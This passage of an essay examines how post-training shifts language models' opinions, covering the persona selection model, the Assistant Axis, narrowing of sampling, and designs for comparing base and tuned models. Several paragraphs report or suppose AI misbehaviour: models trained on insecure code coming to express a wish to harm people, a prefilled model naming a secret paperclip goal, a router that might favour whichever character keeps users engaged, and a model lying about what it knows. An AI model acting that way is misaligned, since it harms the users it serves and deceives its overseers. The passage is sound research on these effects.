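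Riffe and colleagues warn against interpreting the part of the difference that comes from weights group by group. When only the weights change, the first group's term is −0.5 × 80%, or −40 points, which suggests that losing this group lowered agreement by 40 points. If we count disagreement instead, the same group's term is −0.5 × 20%, or −10 points, although disagreement should rise by as much as agreement falls. Only the sum over all groups is meaningful, because any weight one group loses goes to another.

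The formula also needs a rate for every group in both models. If the assistant answers only as a member of the second group, its answers don't show how it would answer as a member of the others, so the unchanged rates for those groups in the table are an assumption. A researcher could instruct the assistant to answer as a member of the first group, but those answers would come from an assistant playing that person.

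Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured something close to the two parts. They trained models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, using everyday decisions that offered one action for each side. Then they tested which side the models took when the prompt named no perspective, and whether the models could still answer for either side when instructed to.

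Models trained by supervised fine-tuning changed their default very quickly, choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. Their ability to answer for the other side declined as training went on. Most failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which answer belonged to the other side, and only a small share were refusals. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models to recognise the two sides, the models regained much of the lost ability, while their default mostly stayed the same. The default resembles the author weights, and the ability to voice the other side resembles the rates, so the experiment suggests that the two can change separately. But the experiment used deliberately one-sided training, and at least one of its starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant.

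Reward training can change both the groups' rates of agreement and their weights. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If "disagree" gets enough extra reward to multiply the odds of agreement by 0.48, agreement falls from 58% to 40%. Applying the same factor to each group's answers lowers the groups' rates to 66%, 24% and 17%. It also changes the weights to 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24, because groups that often give the rewarded answer gain weight. The change in rates accounts for about 14 of the 18 points, and the change in weights for about 4. Because the reward doesn't depend on who is speaking, a network could also arrive at 40% through other changes in rates and weights.

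### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, which attributes most of the change to a change of speaker. On this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus, and their essay collects the evidence for it.

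In a stricter version, a training example has the same effect as a sentence in the context. Characters who would probably have given the example's reply become more likely and the others less likely, as in Bayes' rule. Training would then change only these probabilities, and the fall from 58% to 40% would come entirely from a change in which character answers. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

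Part of that evidence comes from cases where training a model on one behaviour also changes others. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if training selects a character, because someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than others to be malicious. The broader change did not appear when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits the same explanation, since a helpful person might well write it when asked.

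Assistants also do things that post-training is unlikely to have taught them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers wrote the start of a reply in which Claude Opus 4 was about to state its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The models probably learned these ways of talking from pretraining texts.

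Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made malicious, one internal feature strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in base training, still steer the same traits after post-training. However, a direction can still steer a trait even if the opinions that go with that trait have changed, so this doesn't show that the groups' rates stayed the same.

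An example in the essay's appendix shows how a change of speaker and a change of behaviour can produce the same text. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, which changes how one speaker answers, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which changes the weight given to each speaker.

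Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They place one possibility, a "router", between the views of the model as an alien creature and as an operating system. A router is a simple mechanism that selects which character to simulate. If it were trained to keep users engaged, it might switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even though none of the characters has that aim. A survey of such an assistant would again collect answers from several characters.

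Post-training can also affect text that is not the Assistant's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. One explanation in the essay is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more common in everything the model writes, perhaps in all its characters. If this also happens with opinions, the rates of other speakers change as well as the weights.

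### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant among the characters a network can represent. They instructed three assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as a jester, a consultant or a ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the network's internal activity over the answers for each role, which gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, and calculated the directions along which the roles differed most.

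In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or unconventional roles, such as the bard, to sober ones, such as the reviewer and the consultant. Each model's normal answers as the Assistant lay almost at the sober end of this direction, but well away from both ends of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the line from the average role to the normal Assistant.

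Steering, which means adding a multiple of this direction to the network's activity while it writes, changes which character the model writes as. When researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using axes extracted from the corresponding assistants. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer who described a religious purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing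 and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

The direction that marks the Assistant after post-training therefore already represents a kind of helpful person in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from such human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Steering changed who the base models wrote as, which is good evidence that post-training can work by changing author weights. But the base models answered no survey questions, so we don't know how much of a difference in opinions comes from changed author weights. One could test this by steering a base model towards the Assistant, giving it a survey, and measuring how much of the gap between its answers and the trained assistant's disappears.

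The study also found that the main directions in the base version of Gemma were nearly identical to those in the assistant. This result is weaker than it looks because the base model was given answers that the assistant had written in each role, so part of the similarity may come from differences already present between those answers.

The Assistant's character also varies somewhat with the conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept all three models close to their usual position on the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. A slightly different character could therefore answer the same survey question after a talk about grief than after a request to fix a program.

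### An assistant playing a respondent

To compare the groups' rates in both models, researchers have to get the assistant to speak as somebody else. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the result may be "second-order simulation", in which the model simulates the Assistant and the Assistant plays a respondent. A base model given an interview with a Republican can continue it as any of many different Republicans, but an assistant told to be a Republican may give the answer the Assistant considers typical of Republicans, possibly every time.

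Grief-Albert and colleagues also name a simpler explanation, that post-training narrows a model's outputs directly rather than through a character. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found such narrowing in tasks that involve no respondent. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it stated both probabilities correctly when asked to describe the distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

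They then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five such target distributions. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.442 at the end of post-training. Further training on ordinary text and code did not increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more such tokens scored 0.168, slightly closer to the target than its base model.

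Narrowing can also make groups look more different than they are. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, a distance of 0.20. If a model squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1, agreement becomes 69% and 31%, and the distance grows to 0.38. The exaggerated group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in assistants therefore fit either explanation.

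The two explanations differ on whether the most probable answer can change. Squaring the probabilities makes the top answer more probable but never replaces it, whereas an Assistant with a mistaken idea of Republicans could prefer the wrong answer. On Psych-201, post-trained models' top answers match people's less often, which suggests that post-training does more than narrow the distribution. This doesn't establish second-order simulation, because post-training could change the top answer for other reasons.

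Some evidence suggests that the Assistant stays involved when a model plays another role. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote short news summaries as 22 characters, including a pirate, a dragon and a librarian. The model then judged, in each role, whether it had written a given summary. For the characters least like the Assistant, the best predictor of this judgement was how much less uncertain the model was about the summary's words when reading as that character than as the Assistant. When G. tried each of the 22 characters in place of the Assistant as the standard of comparison, the Assistant was still among the best three standards for seven of the eight least similar characters. These are correlations in one model, and recognising a text is a different task from answering a survey, but they are what one would expect if the Assistant remains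 a reference point for other roles.

### Giving both models an assistant's conversation

One way to make the comparison fair is to have both models continue the same conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, so that the text and the speaker's role are the same. Researchers used base models as rudimentary assistants in this way before post-training replaced the method. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt of fourteen example conversations.

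The two models still differ in their idea of an assistant. The base model may spread probability across a butler, a call-centre worker and a robot from a novel, while post-training has mostly settled which kind of assistant the trained model plays. A difference in their answers would show how post-training changed the model's version of the role. That difference is closer to a change of view than the one in the raw comparison, though part of it may still be a shift in probability among kinds of assistant.

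Recent corpora complicate this comparison. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in training corpora. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a 2020 corpus. It is rare in Dolma, a later corpus from the Allen Institute, and almost 10,000 times as common in the supervised fine-tuning data the study examined. A large model can learn how chatbots talk even from a rare phrase, and the training data for recent base models often also includes instructions paired with replies.

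*Base LLMs refuse too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones when the prompt introduces a helpful and polite assistant. One commenter finds this unsurprising because assistants in text often refuse, and another adds that a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples. According to another comment, the base training data for Qwen2 included instruction data and text from an earlier Qwen model. If a base model and the assistant trained from it give the same answer when the prompt is a conversation with an assistant, the base model may have worked out what a helpful person would say, or it may be copying an older chatbot.

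### Giving both models the same person

A researcher can instead have both models answer as the same human speaker, but the prompts usually still differ. For example, Grief-Albert et al. and Kang et al. told only the assistants to play a person, so the assistants had to interpret a request before answering in that role.

Giving both models the same raw transcript removes this difference. Post-trained models often behave much like base models when the text isn't formatted as a chat. For example, given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the rest of a computer file in which the sentence might have appeared. But the anthrax example shows that some of the Assistant's habits persist outside chats, so the Assistant may still influence the answers even with the same transcript.

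*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) comes close to this design. It gives base and instruction-tuned models the same task of answering political questions as particular candidates. For Llama 70B, the average probability of "yes" was 55.2% in the base model and 50.4% in the tuned one, a difference of about 5 points. But "yes" was the more probable answer in 70% of the 1,222 cases for the base model and 53% for the tuned one, a difference of 17 points. The base model's probabilities mostly lay a little above one half, so counting only the more probable answer turned a slight preference into a large majority. The tuned models were better at predicting the individual candidate's answers, the opposite of the result on Psych-201, so the advantage of base models may depend on the task. The design also fails when a base model's answers don't depend on the person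 at all, as with the OLMo base model, which answered no in every case.

### Using the same range of contexts

A comparison can also cover many contexts, with each context given the same weight for both models. The base model in the earlier example agrees 50% of the time in a lettered questionnaire, 35% in an interview and 70% in a letter to a newspaper. Suppose the assistant agrees 40% of the time in all three. The assistant is then 10 points lower in the questionnaire, 5 points higher in the interview and 30 points lower in the letter. The average difference is about −12 points if the contexts have equal weights, and −5 points if interviews count for 60% and the others for 20% each.

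The separate differences are more informative than either average because they show that the base model's answers depend on the context and the assistant's don't. Kang and colleagues would expect this if post-training fixes the speaker's personality. However, this design doesn't separate weights from rates within any one context.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B. Both versions receive the same scenarios, perspectives, framings and forms of pressure, and one language model scores the answers of both. The study treats the comparison as exploratory because it covers a single model family.

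The choice of measure can affect the comparison even when both models receive the same material. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on ten values, using a standard questionnaire and another measure. Across the model pairs, results on the other measure changed consistently after post-training, but the questionnaire scores did not consistently change in the same way. A study that used only the questionnaire could therefore have described post-training's effect on values differently.

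### Asking both models about a named population

In estimation, both models are asked a question that has a right answer. The population is the same whoever is speaking, so a change of speaker matters less than in emulation. But a base model may still continue the text as an author who knows little about polls would.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistants were mostly better estimators than base models. They also used a different procedure for each, taking one answer from each assistant but averaging several from each base model, because the base models' estimates varied more. Averaging usually reduces errors, so it probably helped the base models.

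Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's direct estimates of the public's answers to 100 Pew questions differed from the actual answers by a total variation distance of 0.22. When it answered as 100 described people, the distance was 0.46. An assistant may therefore estimate opinions more accurately than its base model does while expressing fewer of them.

### What the raw difference still shows

The raw comparison is still useful for measuring how post-training changes the answers people get, whether it changed the weights or the rates. If the base model and the assistant receive the same prompt, and the sample is large enough, the difference between their answers is an effect of post-training. With the figures from the start of this section, a million people who asked about the statement would get about 580,000 favourable answers from the base model and 400,000 from the assistant.

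The comparison supports a claim such as "post-training lowered agreement by 18 points on this prompt". It doesn't support "post-training changed the model's opinion", which requires the speaker to be the same before and after training. It also doesn't show that agreement would fall in a different context, or that the assistant can no longer argue for the statement.

Even a claim about output depends on how a researcher treats answers that take no side. *Whose Side Are You On?* measures how consistent a model's political answers are across differently worded prompts. For Qwen2.5 14B, consistency fell from 56.5% in the base model to 54.2% in the assistant when all answers counted, but rose from 63.0% to 70.3% when neutral and unsure answers were excluded. Neutral answers became more common in post-training, so excluding them removes part of the effect a user would notice.

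Developers can also compare the default answers of several models trained from the same base. Liu and colleagues did this with models trained on survey answers, varying one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples. The effect was weaker on new questions, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In one further test, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples removed a political preference, while training on balanced pairs of better and worse answers left most of it in place. A developer who only counted the opinions in the training data would have missed these effects.
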